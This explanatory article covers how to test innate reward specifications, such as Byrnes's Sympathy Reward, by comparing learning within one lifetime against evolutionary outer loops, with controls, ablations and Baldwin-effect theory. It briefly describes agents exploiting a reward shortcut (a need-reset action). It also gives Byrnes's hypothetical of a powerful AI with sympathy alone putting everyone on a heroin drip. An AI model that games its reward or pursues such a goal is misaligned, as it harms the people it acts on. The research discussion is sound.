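# Testing innate reward specifications: learning within one lifetime versus optimization across many

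## What an innate reward specification is, and two ways to test one

An innate reward specification is a written proposal for the reward function that an agent starts life with, precise enough for a programmer to code. Reward functions are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and acts, and the reward function returns a number, positive for good and negative for bad. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Since many actions lead to reward only later, most such agents also learn a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1, the value of a situation is the average of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ over the futures that follow from it.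 Learning adjusts the value function toward the rewards the agent receives, and the policy toward actions of higher value. The reward function normally stays as the programmer wrote it.

The reward specification is usually a tiny part of the program, but it has an outsize effect. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of a program that plays Reversi. If the program receives a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, training makes it better and better at winning. With the two signs swapped, training makes the same program expert at losing.

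### A brain in two parts

Byrnes thinks that human brains have a reward function too, and that human kindness grows out of it. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series on brain-like AI last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into two subsystems by how they come to work. More than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, forms what he calls the Learning Subsystem. Its architecture and learning rules are innate, but its billions or trillions of adjustable connections start out random. Its output is therefore useless to the animal early in life (it may cause twitching), and experience then shapes it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares this subsystem to an untrained artificial neural network.

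The hypothalamus and brainstem form the Steering Subsystem, where the genome specifies particular rules. Some are simple reflexes, such as getting goosebumps in the cold. Others make up the reward function, which treats pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. Byrnes guesses that it includes dozens of innate drives. He uses the split between steering and learning to explain why a squirrel and a human want such different things even though their learning machinery is loosely similar. In his deliberately oversimplified version, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards high social status.

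In machine-learning terms, the larger part is an untrained learner, an agent whose adjustable weights start at random, so it has no useful behavior at first. Byrnes's own term, from *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, is slightly broader and covers any memory that starts out empty. Researchers dispute how much of a real brain starts this way. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that animals have extensive innate behavior from birth.

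Social instincts, meaning innate reactions or drives concerning other individuals, are the hard case for this picture. A genome can wire a detector for an expanding dark blob overhead to a running-away circuit, and mice apparently have one, but it cannot do the same for a friend's disappointment. The neurons that will come to represent that idea have not yet learned to do so, and nothing labels them once they have. Byrnes has worked for years on how evolution solved this problem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he writes that the ideal answer would look like "legible pseudocode" that agrees with everyday behavior, with evolution and with what neurons do. He calls the two-part division rock-solid in his own mind, but he rates the particular social circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

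### What a programmer would have to write down

One of those proposals is Sympathy Reward, which Byrnes set out in *Social drives 1* (2025). A person receives positive reward when a friend or an admired figure seems to feel pleasure, and negative reward when that figure seems to feel displeasure. It is one of four outputs that he attributes to a single circuit. If the brain has marked the other person as an enemy, the sign flips and their suffering becomes pleasant. And if the other person happens to be thinking about *you*, the same signal works as a reward for being liked, which he calls Approval Reward. (The fourth output, for enemies who are thinking about you, makes people pick fights.)

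Byrnes presents the circuit in prose and diagrams. A programmer's first draft of the sympathy part might be

$$r = w \cdot c \cdot a \cdot \max(f, 0) \cdot p$$

where $c$ is 1 while the agent has another individual in mind and 0 otherwise, $p$ is how pleased or displeased that individual seems, $f$ runs from enemy (negative) to friend (positive), $a$ is how much seems to be at stake, and $w$ sets the strength of the whole drive. The multiplication is a simplification, and as it stands the line would also pay out for being liked, unless the programmer adds a further condition to keep Approval Reward out. Every symbol needs a definition before the code will run.

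For $c$, Byrnes proposes innate detectors for cues such as faces, voices and gait, plus a learned predictor that lets the signal fire when someone is only thinking about an absent person. The signal can fire for things that aren't people, as when someone feels sorry for a teddy bear. It can also fail to fire when someone looks at a human being without viscerally registering a person.

The quantity $p$ is much harder to compute, since no sense organ detects what somebody else feels. Byrnes's solution uses the agent's own feelings. Over a lifetime, a predictor in the brain learns to associate the agent's *idea* of feeling pleased with actually being pleased. When the agent then notices another person, it stops attending to its own bodily signals for a fraction of a second. Any idea of a feeling that is active at that moment is about the other person, but the predictor responds as though the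 feeling were the agent's own. The predictor must not learn during that moment, so the circuit has to switch its learning rate off and on again. The output reflects how the friend *seems* to be doing, which may be wrong.

Arousal, $a$, is included because a boss and a neighbor may both count as friends, but the boss's mood matters more. Byrnes admits that he is "a bit hazy" on how the brain calculates and updates $f$. He guesses that anyone who resembles people who have made one's life better will feel like a friend, but a programmer would have to invent the rest of the calculation.

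The timing of the reward also matters. In Byrnes's example, if an unpleasant signal came only while a spider was in view, an animal would learn to close its eyes. The signal has to continue while the animal merely believes that a spider is near, and Sympathy Reward likewise has to fire at the thought of a friend in trouble far away. *Reward Function Design* (2025) calls such rewards "non-behaviorist" because they depend on what the agent is thinking, whereas nearly every reward function in the technical literature depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Non-behaviorist rewards are awkward to simulate. Both $c$ and $p$ take their input from inside a network that begins at random, so part of the reward function has to learn during the same life as the agent it is training. Giving the agent its companion's true well-being as a number is a tempting shortcut and reasonable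 to test, but it is a simpler drive than the one Byrnes proposed.

Byrnes's latest attempt at the engineering side, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), leaves much unresolved. He considers three ways to get concepts of emotion that the reward code can find: copying the brain's method, letting a system watch a lot of people and then having programmers locate and label the concepts it has formed, or building the concepts by hand. He leans toward labeling and suspects that building them by hand is incoherent. He thinks all three would benefit from a comprehensive model of human emotions, but he knows of none.

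Sympathy Reward, even correctly programmed, need not produce a kind agent. A friend's suffering is unpleasant under this drive, and the agent can stop the unpleasantness either by helping the friend or by looking away and thinking about something else. Byrnes says the real puzzle is why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend, and he credits much of it to other drives, including Approval Reward. In a very powerful AI, he expects Sympathy Reward by itself to lead to something like strapping everyone to a table on a heroin drip. So an experimenter who implements only this drive and gets an agent that avoids companions in distress may have confirmed the proposal. The experimenter therefore needs to say beforehand which behavior the specification predicts.

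### One life or many

Both kinds of test depend on the idea of a lifetime, which is the whole run of one learner, from its initial state (the weights and settings it has before any experience) to its end. A lifetime can contain many episodes. A simulated agent may repeat the same encounter ten thousand times, with the world reset each time, and all of those episodes belong to one lifetime as long as the agent carries its weights forward. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, makes the corresponding distinction in biology between what an organism learns over a single lifespan and what its species has accumulated and passes on through the genome.

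In the first setup, a person writes the reward function, for example the formula above with a number for $w$ and a rule for each of the other symbols. The program draws the agent's weights at random and puts it in a world with at least one companion whose condition can change. The companion might be hungry, or stuck behind a door. The agent acts, the code computes a reward, and the learning rule adjusts the weights a little, repeating for perhaps millions of steps. During the run, the experimenter records how often the agent opens the door and what it gives up to do so. The experimenter then discards the weights and starts the next run from a new random draw, so nothing the first agent learned carries over to the second.

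The other setup adds an outer loop, a process that adjusts agents across many lifetimes and keeps what scores well. A typical evolutionary version goes like this:

1. The program creates a population of agents that differ in some heritable way.
2. Each agent lives a lifetime, during which it may or may not learn.
3. The program gives each agent a fitness score.
4. Low scorers disappear. High scorers leave copies with small random changes.
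5. The copies live their own lifetimes, and the cycle runs for many generations.

Meta-learning trains over many tasks or lifetimes so that the resulting agent does well in a new one. It has the same nesting, but often replaces the copying and mutation with calculated adjustments.

The fitness measure used for selection can differ from the reward that agents learn from. Agents could learn from Sympathy Reward during life while the outer loop keeps those whose group gathers the most food. Anything that raises the group's harvest will then spread, and that may include helping, even if sympathy didn't cause it. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having a slow outer objective, such as death or reproductive fitness, that trains and constrains a much faster inner learner. An outer loop can also produce skill without any learning during life. In a project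 described in the Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, agents with small neural networks forage on a grid and change only through mutation. They have no learning signal, so any skill they have at finding food came from selection.

The most important choice in a test of innate drives is what the outer loop passes from one lifetime to the next. An experiment may pass on one of the four main candidates or all four together.

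- **Initial weights.** A newborn whose weights already favor moving toward a trapped companion can help before it has received any reward at all. In some designs offspring also get the weights that their parent learned during life.
- **The learning rule**, meaning the formula by which experience changes the weights. A rule that evolved among companions could make helping easy to pick up from very little reward.
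- **Settings** such as the learning rate, the number of layers or the discount $\gamma$. These look innocent, though a more patient agent may well find cooperation worthwhile where an impatient one does not.
- **Reward parameters**, such as $w$ or the threshold at which a stranger counts as a friend. In this case the outer loop is rewriting the specification itself.

### Who did the design work

Byrnes has a view on which of these setups resembles a brain. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) he argues against a popular comparison, in which training a neural network plays the part of evolution and the trained network plays the part of the brain that evolution designed. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities.) His replacement is "genome = code":

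| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The source code for training and running a Pac-Man player |
| Learning within one lifetime | Training the Pac-Man player |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained Pac-Man player |

The table leaves out evolution because the engineers who write the code take its place. On this analogy, the single-lifetime test is the natural one, because a person writes down what the genome would have contained and training corresponds to childhood.

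Byrnes thinks it quite plausible that people will use outer loops to tune "a handful of legible adjustable parameters" in an algorithm that humans designed and can read. He objects to the outer loop as lead designer, where the search works out what the inner algorithm fundamentally is and the programmers struggle to understand the result. He argues that automated design suits algorithms that take little compute to run but are very complicated, such as an image classifier. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles, so he thinks people should expect to write those themselves. *AI-GAs* (2019) instead proposes algorithms that generate the AI. It argues that assembling a general AI by hand from dozens or hundreds of separate building blocks fits badly with a scientific culture of small teams and frequent papers, and would probably take a very large,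 dedicated team years or decades.

Byrnes's argument is about how people will build AGI, not how to run experiments, and he has a separate objection to searching over reward functions. But the distinction applies well enough to experiments. Anyone can read the specification that results when an outer loop picks a value for $w$, but not when it shapes a million initial weights. The harder case is in between, when a person writes the whole reward function and the outer loop produces the newborn agent that receives it. The specification is then readable, but it may have little influence on the agent's behavior.

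### Why the drive itself matters

Byrnes cares where an agent's kindness comes from, not only whether it is kind, for reasons he gives in *Two paths forward*. One way to make a safe AGI is to decide what its goals should be and build it to have them. The other, which he calls the social-instinct path, is to give it something like the innate drives that sometimes make people behave well, presumably after removing the drives behind spite and lust for power. On that path the designers won't know in advance exactly what the goals will be, so their confidence rests on understanding the process that produces them.

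Byrnes does not think researchers will be able to argue that an AGI is safe simply by expecting it to behave as people do. That argument would require the AGI to resemble a human in every respect, but an AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and researchers will probably recover only part of the circuitry. They would instead need a more difficult argument, based on how particular drives combine with particular experience to produce particular motives. Byrnes hopes that trials in a sealed-off environment will provide more evidence but doubts that they would be enough by themselves. An agent that behaved well in such a trial for unknown reasons would be of little use to this program, because nobody would know which part of it to copy or what would happen in a new environment.

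Evidence from human subjects may not settle much either. When a reader of *Social drives 1* suggested several psychology experiments, Byrnes replied that he could easily explain the results whichever way they came out, partly because nobody knows what a subject is thinking at a given moment. In a simulation, by contrast, the experimenter writes the drive, records every reward and can run the same life again with one line of code changed. But the experimenter also chooses what the agent starts with, and an outer loop may have optimized that over a thousand generations. If such an agent, with Sympathy Reward in its code, leaves its food and opens the door for its companion, its kindness could come from the proposed drive or from that earlier optimization.

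## How to separate the reward's effect from what the learner inherited

To find out where that agent's kindness came from, the experimenter has to change the reward and the newborn agent separately. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives a formula that keeps the two apart. It defines an optimal reward function as the one that gives its learners the highest average fitness over a range of environments. Fitness is scored separately from reward, so the best reward function may be very different from the fitness measure.

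### The optimal reward objective

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, wrote this idea down for agents whose policies are neural networks:

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0 \sim \Theta,\; \mathcal{T} \sim p(\mathcal{T})}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\eta(\tau \mid \theta_0)}\big[G^{\text{life}}\big]\Big]$$

- $\eta$ is the set of numbers that define the reward function. For Sympathy Reward it would include $w$ and any numbers in the rules for the other symbols.
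- $\theta_0$ is the newborn agent's policy weights, and $\Theta$ is the random distribution they come from.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is a task, such as a particular layout of rooms with a companion behind one of the doors, and $p(\mathcal{T})$ is the distribution of tasks.
- $\tau$ is the record of one lifetime, with everything the agent observed, did and received. $p_\eta(\tau \mid \theta_0)$ is the probability of that record, given the starting weights and the reward.
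- $G^{\text{life}}$ is the lifetime return, $\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$, for a life of $L$ steps. Here $r$ is the task's own score, which plays the part of fitness. It is not the reward that $\eta$ defines.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over whatever its subscript lists.

The reward acts within a lifetime $\tau$. After each step, a learning rule $f$ computes new weights from the old ones and the reward, $\theta_t = f(\theta_{t-1}, \eta)$. To estimate $J(\eta)$, a program averages the scores of many lifetimes, each with new random weights and a new task. Only $\eta$ persists from one lifetime to the next. Singh and colleagues' pseudocode has the same structure, with a new table of tiny random values for every environment.

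Someone who wants to test a hand-written specification doesn't need to search for the best $\eta$. They can run the procedure at the one $\eta$ they wrote, and replace the lifetime return with the behavior that the specification predicts. If $S$ is the share of encounters in which the agent gives food to its companion, the effect of the reward is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0 \sim \Theta}\big[S \mid \eta\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0 \sim \Theta}\big[S \mid \eta_{\text{neutral}}\big]$$

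where $\eta_{\text{neutral}}$ is the same reward function with the social term set to zero. The agent still gets its reward for eating.

### What changes when the newborn is optimized too

Many outer loops maximize something else:

$$J(\eta, \theta_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T} \sim p(\mathcal{T})}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\eta(\tau \mid \theta_0)}\big[G^{\text{life}}\big]\Big]$$

The symbols mean what they did before, but $\theta_0$ is no longer a random draw to average over. The outer loop chooses it, along with $\eta$, and passes it on. A high score can then come from either, because

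$$\max_{\eta,\,\theta_0} J(\eta, \theta_0) \;\ge\; \max_{\theta_0} J(\eta_{\text{neutral}}, \theta_0)$$

The right-hand side is the best score available with no social reward. It may be nearly as high as the left-hand side if a newborn network can already contain a good policy for freeing companions. An outer loop that finds such a policy could leave Sympathy Reward in the code with almost no effect. In many conditions, selection favors inborn behavior over learned behavior.

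In one special case the reward and the starting state are exactly interchangeable. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, considered two agents that use Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Attach a number $\Phi(s)$ to each situation, for example the companion's well-being. One agent gets an extra reward whenever it moves from $s$ to $s'$:

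$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With $\gamma$ close to 1, this is roughly the change in the companion's well-being. The other agent never gets the extra reward but starts life with $\Phi(s)$ already added to each of its estimates. After each experience, Q-learning corrects an estimate in proportion to an error. For the agent with the extra reward, the error is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

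The other agent's error comes out the same, because $\Phi(s')$ enters through its estimate for the new situation and $\Phi(s)$ through its estimate for the old one. Given the same experiences, both agents make the same corrections all their lives. Their estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is equal for every action in a given situation, so any policy that depends only on the differences between the actions' estimates will choose identically for both agents. An observer therefore couldn't tell from their behavior which agent has a social reward and which has none.

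The theorem covers only rewards of this form, which never change which policy is best in the long run. Sympathy Reward continues for as long as a friend is doing well, so the theorem generally doesn't cover it. Still, the example shows that even careful observation of behavior may not be enough to separate a reward's effect from what the learner inherited. Deleting $F$ from the first agent's code would change its behavior, but the second agent has no $F$ to delete.

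### Three sources of the same behavior

The specified drive may produce the behavior through learning, which is what a test of the specification is supposed to detect.

The behavior may also come from the inherited initial state, either as a ready-made habit or as an unusual readiness to acquire one.

It may also come from details that a search added to the reward. The objective $J(\eta)$ does not rule this out, because it preserves $\eta$, which includes those details. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, fitness increased only when an agent was not hungry. Yet the best of 3,240 candidate rewards also penalized thirst, because a thirsty agent in that world could not eat. The thirst penalty worked best near 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range of values did better than no penalty.

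A more recent search selected reward details that are harder to justify. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, wrote a reward with four needs, which an agent in a small grid world satisfies by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. The search set twelve numbers: the weight of each need, how far one event relieves it, and how fast it returns. In one of the two rewards selected, the needs for picking up, dropping and toggling never return, so the agent is rewarded only for the first of each in an episode. Metoyer thinks this suited the two training tasks, which both involve a key and a door. In a world with several doors, the agent may use up its door reward on the wrong one, though Metoyer did not test that explanation.

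Suppose a similar search tuned a sympathy reward so that most of the reward came from touching doors. The agents would free many companions, and the file might still be called `sympathy_reward`. The remedy is to inspect the tuned values, remove the search's additions one at a time, and run the original hand-written version alongside the searched one.

### A worked example

The table uses invented numbers. Each cell gives the proportion of encounters in which an agent shares food with its companion, with all agents measured at the same age.

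| | Neutral reward | Proposed reward | Effect of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 5% | 35% | +30 points |
| Inherited start | 80% | 85% | +5 points |

A paper that reported only the 85% would be misleading, especially if readers compared it with the 5% of an ordinary untrained agent, because those agents differ in both starting point and reward. With the inherited start and no social reward, agents share 80% of the time, so at this age the reward adds only 5 points. The random-start row is much more informative, though its result is less impressive. There the social reward raises sharing from 5% to 35%, and inheritance cannot explain the difference.

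There is no single correct way to divide the 80-point gain between the reward and the inherited start, because their effects overlap. Adding the reward first accounts for 30 points, which leaves 50 for the inherited start. In the opposite order, the inherited start accounts for 75 points and the reward for 5.

The 5 points may also understate the drive because of a ceiling. If the companion is out of reach in 14% of encounters, no agent can share more than 86% of the time. Agents with an inherited start then have only 6 points left to gain, and the reward adds 5 of them. A ceiling at 100% would explain less, because even in odds, which allow for the shrinking room near the top, the reward multiplies sharing about tenfold in the random row and only 1.4-fold in the inherited row. An experimenter who suspects a ceiling can make sharing require a greater sacrifice until the inherited agents share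 about half the time, then run all four cells again.

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) includes a two-by-two comparison of this kind, using simulated walking and running robots. The outer loop evolved a loss function, the formula that determines how a network changes after experience, and in some runs it also evolved the starting policy. The comparison crossed an ordinary or evolved loss with a random or evolved start. The evolved start helped most when the robot had little to explore, and much less when a four-legged robot had to find a target in an unknown direction. An evolved loss isn't a proposed social drive, but the same two-by-two design can be applied directly to one.

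Starting policies that evolved with the new loss often scored lower at first and higher by the end than those that evolved with the ordinary one. An inherited starting policy can therefore be fitted to the reward it evolved with. The two cells in the table with inherited starting policies must use the same newborn weights, or the comparison will again change two things at once.

### Controls on the learner

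The easiest control is to measure behavior at birth, by putting the newborn in front of a trapped companion with learning switched off. If it opens the door, the proposed reward cannot have taught it that behavior in this lifetime. If it does nothing useful, it has no ready-made habit of helping, but it may still have inherited a talent for learning one. In the *Evolved Policy Gradients* comparison, agents with evolved starting policies began at about the same score as agents without them, even where the evolved start later helped.

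In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in language models. They took two saved versions of one model from different points in its training. Both got 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems right, so they would have looked equal in a test at birth, before any further training. After the same further training with reward for correct answers, the best run from one version reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%.

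Resetting the weights deals with both possibilities if each lifetime starts from a new random draw. But it keeps the learning rule and its settings, which an outer loop may also have shaped. Singh and colleagues reset the agent's values each time, but they still judged each reward by its best result over a range of learning and exploration rates. For a fair comparison, the neutral reward needs as much tuning as the proposed one.

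Resetting also takes many runs, because results vary between random starts. In one of Metoyer's tasks, agents with only the task's own reward had an average success rate of 0.286 over training, with a standard deviation of 0.333 across 20 runs. If sharing varied that much, the difference between two cells of 20 runs would have a standard error of about 10 points, twice the 5-point effect in the invented table. The runs should also use random seeds that the search never used. Metoyer's search scored each candidate on three seeds per task, and its top candidate's score fell from 0.707 to 0.587 on new seeds. Scores also fell for the other two finalists from the same search method, although they rose for all three finalists from a plain random search.

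Another control gives the reward to a different learner, with another network, learning algorithm or body. This tests whether the reward works only for the agent it was optimized with. The rewards that Zheng and colleagues learned passed such a test, while inherited policies did badly when the actions changed meaning. A failure is harder to interpret, since the new learner may be bad at learning. The experimenter should check that it can learn to find food before concluding anything about sympathy.

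### Controls on the reward

The reward removal test sets the proposed term to zero and leaves everything else unchanged, including the newborn weights, the world and the reward for eating. If sharing continues, the term wasn't necessary for it, at least during the test. If sharing stops, the term had an effect, but that effect may have little to do with sympathy.

An ablation in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) shows why removing a reward isn't enough to establish that the learner needs that particular reward. The agent, a language model doing simulated science tasks, got an intrinsic reward for exploring. Without it, learning leveled off at a lower score. But when the experimenters substituted a standard novelty bonus, the agent ended up doing about as well as with the original, so some reward for exploring was enough.

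To test whether an effect depends on the sympathy reward's connection to the companion's condition, the experiment can use a sham reward that lacks this connection but has the same average, spread and timing. One way to make it is to record the sympathy rewards from one agent's life and play them back to another agent in a separate run. The average should match because it can affect exploration. If an agent's estimates start near zero and everything it has tried brought a negative reward, it will favor untried actions and so explore more. Singh and colleagues suspect that their simplest fitness-based reward did very poorly because it never went below zero and missed this benefit.

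A sham reward can have a large effect. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on a standard test by 29.1 percentage points, and assigning rewards at random raised it by 21.4, so only 7.7 points of the gain depended on rewarding correctness. Random reward often failed to help models from other families. Shao and colleagues think their training algorithm amplified habits the model already had, such as reasoning in computer code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gain to test problems that had leaked into the model's earlier training, while *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for random reward to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, considers it unresolved.

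Mao and colleagues came closest to isolating the learner's effect. They trained two saved versions of a model on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. With answers from the earlier version, the earlier learner gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With answers from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Neither the rewards nor the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance can explain these differences between the learners, because both learners received the same rewards for the same answers. A test of innate drives therefore has to start the sham-reward run from the same newborn agent as the real-reward run, because a sham reward's effect on a randomly initialized agent is weak evidence of its effect on an agent with an inherited starting point.

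Unfamiliar worlds test whether behavior follows the companion's condition or an old routine. In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, the outer loop used only targets to the right of the four-legged robot. When the target was on the left, an agent that had inherited its whole policy kept walking the wrong way, though more slowly. Agents that started with random policies and learned from the evolved loss found the new targets. Sympathy Reward could be tested in a world where opening the door hurts the companion. An agent with a door-opening routine would keep opening it, while an agent that learns from the drive should stop once it has had time to discover the harm.

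A learner can fail in a new world because of its reward, even if it inherited no behavior. Metoyer added an action that reset the agent's needs, which produced reward without any useful work, and retrained agents from random weights. Average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136. These agents had inherited no behavior, so the weakness lay in the reward and its interaction with learning. The search that produced the reward had used only worlds without such a shortcut.

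### Why removal takes time

A removal test can give different results in the first hour and by the end of the agent's life. Byrnes writes in *Social drives 1* that a learned desire lasts only if it captures a real and persistent pattern in the reward; otherwise the brain soon unlearns it. A desire for something that merely resembles a reward can last for a while, until the learning algorithm detects the difference. He is describing desires acquired during life, but the same logic applies to an inborn habit, as long as the agent keeps learning.

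Suppose, for example, that a newborn Q-learning agent inherits a high estimate for sharing, and the experimenter has removed the social reward. If sharing now brings no reward and leads to no state of value, each act of sharing multiplies the estimate by $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.01$, about 37% of the inherited estimate remains after 100 acts of sharing and about 5% after 300. Eventually it drops below the estimate for eating the food, and the agent mostly stops sharing.

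The 80% in the invented table might therefore describe only one point in the agent's life. Suppose it came from the thousandth encounter, and that by the hundred-thousandth, sharing had fallen to 10% under the neutral reward but stayed at 85% under the proposed one (these numbers are invented too). The proposed reward would then have a large effect, because it would maintain the sharing that was present at birth. A researcher who stopped at the thousandth encounter would miss this effect, and one who looked only at the end might wrongly conclude that the reward had taught the agent to share. Researchers therefore need to measure sharing repeatedly, from birth to the end of the experiment.

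Some inherited habits never fade. If sharing doesn't reduce the agent's reward, there is no pressure to unlearn it. An agent that always shares may also never discover that keeping the food would earn more reward, and one whose learning rate has dropped to zero can't change at all. Before interpreting a habit that survives removal of the reward, the experimenter needs to know that the agent could have lost it. One check is to give the newborn a second habit that is useless and slightly harmful, such as turning in a circle before each meal, and see how long it takes to disappear.

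## Theory of when selection makes behavior inborn

An outer loop doesn't always make a behavior inborn. It may leave the behavior to learning for thousands of generations, or make half of it inborn. Researchers have used small mathematical models to study when each outcome occurs. Most of these models contain no companions, but they are still useful for planning a social test because they give some idea of whether an outer loop will produce agents that help from birth.

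### Hinton and Nowlan's twenty connections

Hinton and Nowlan built the first computer model of the question in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Their imaginary organism has a brain with 20 possible connections, which are useless unless all 20 are right. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 fixes the connection correctly, a 0 fixes it wrongly, and a ? leaves it as a switch that the organism sets during life. The organism learns by trying random settings of its switches, and if it hits the right combination, it stops and keeps it.

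Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, lists the details. The population had 1,000 organisms, with up to 1,000 guesses each. In the first generation a gene had a 25% chance of being 1, a 25% chance of being 0 and a 50% chance of being ?. An organism that succeeded after $i$ guesses had fitness

$$F = 1 + 19\,\frac{1000 - i}{1000}$$

An organism born with every connection right had a fitness of 20, and one that never succeeded had a fitness of 1. Fitter organisms became parents more often, and each child's genes combined a stretch from one parent with a stretch from the other. Children inherited their parents' genes but not the switch settings their parents had learned.

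Without learning, there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, ways to fix the connections. All but one have the same fitness, so selection can't favor combinations that are closer to the correct one. A population of 1,000 tries at most 50,000 combinations in 50 generations. With learning, any organism that has no 0s can find the correct combination by chance. Only about three of the first thousand organisms have no 0s ($0.75^{20}$ is about 0.3%), but those with fewer switches left to set tend to succeed sooner and leave more offspring.

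After 50 generations the 0s had disappeared. About 55% of the genes were 1s and 45% were still ?s.

Through the Baldwin effect, which J. M. Baldwin proposed in 1896, learned behavior can become inborn even though nothing an organism learns enters its genes. Turney divides the effect into two phases. At first, selection favors learning, because an organism with part of an instinct can learn the rest and survive. Later, if the environment is stable, selection favors instinct, because an organism born with the behavior avoids the disadvantages of learning it.

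Lamarckian inheritance passes on what a parent learned, and it can be very fast. In a model from *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a Lamarckian population removed 99% of its initial shortfall in 223 generations when learning was slow, and in two when learning was fast. But Lamarckian inheritance isn't always the better method. Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026) proved in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* that on one family of search problems, the Lamarckian running time rises steeply with a parameter $k$, while the Baldwinian running time does not depend on $k$.

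### Why the learnable positions lasted

The second phase was far from complete after 50 generations because selection weakens as fewer switches remain. An organism with $q$ switches and all its other genes correct has a $1/2^q$ chance of success on each guess. Under the fitness formula, its average fitness is 7.9 with ten switches, 11.6 with nine, 19.96 with one and 20 with none. Replacing the tenth switch with a correct gene raises average fitness by 3.8 points, while replacing the last one raises it by only 0.04. Hinton and Nowlan noted this weak pressure. A few guesses are nearly always enough to set a few switches, so being born with them set makes little difference.

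Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, made the stronger complaint that the 1987 runs showed only that selection favors the ability to learn, since a large share of the behavior never became inborn. They ran the model until every organism was genetically identical, or until the wrong form had taken over some position. The fully inborn solution won in 16.7% of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. They estimated that without learning it would win in about one run in 10 million. Learning therefore made a fully inborn solution far more likely, but most runs still didn't produce one, even though the model was designed to illustrate the effect. Allowing more guesses raised the chance of a fully inborn solution only up to roughly 256 guesses ($2^{0.4 \times 20}$), and lowered it beyond that. Hinton and Nowlan allowed 1,000.

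A footnote in Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 paper is more relevant to innate drives than the simulation. An organism must be able to recognize the right combination when it finds it before the Baldwin effect can start. Hinton and Nowlan suggest that some properties that are now genetic may once have been goals that an organism's ancestors had to learn to reach. Sympathy Reward could have such a history. It might teach agents in early generations to free their companions, and a thousand generations later their descendants might do so from birth, with the reward still in the code but no longer needed. Removing it from the last generation would then change little at first. To find out whether the drive was ever needed, an experimenter has to rerun the whole outer loop without it.

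### What learning costs, and who counts the cost

Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, turned the trade-off into an equation. Suppose an organism is born with behavior $I$ and learns the better behavior $J$. Its fitness is

$$F = f(J) - C(I, J)$$

where $f(J)$ is the fitness of an organism that has $J$ from birth and $C(I,J)$ is the cost of getting from $I$ to $J$. Once everyone can learn $J$, the only differences left are in cost, and selection favors organisms born closer to $J$. The cost includes the energy that learning takes, the time spent performing badly, and the damage from mistakes. Learning has benefits on the other side. It can supply behavior that is very hard to evolve, and, as Ackley and Littman argued from their simulated ecosystem, it can keep up with changes too fast for evolution.

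Selection favors inborn behavior more strongly when an agent's score includes the period in which it is still learning. Mayley distinguishes scoring an agent continually from birth from scoring it only after it has finished learning, which ignores what the agent loses while it learns. Suppose an agent meets a trapped companion 10,000 times and needs the first 2,000 encounters to learn to open the door. If every encounter counts, an agent that opens the door from birth scores 25% more. If only the last 1,000 count, the two agents score the same and selection does not favor the inborn habit. Many machine-learning experiments report performance at the end of training, and an outer loop that selects on that number puts much less pressure on behavior at birth.

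*Relocating Nonlinearity* (Le, 2026) evolved small programs whose output went to a separate learner, which started afresh for each program and produced the final answer. Fitness depended only on that answer. Across 63 combinations of problem and method, evolution built what the learner supplied into the programs in only four, and three of those had no separate learner. In 44, the programs came to depend more on the learner. On one problem, the best program's accuracy without its learner fell from 0.713 to 0.394 over the run, while its accuracy with the learner rose from 0.713 to 1.000. These were prediction problems, with no rewards or companions, but the results are good evidence against assuming that an outer loop will eventually make everything inborn.

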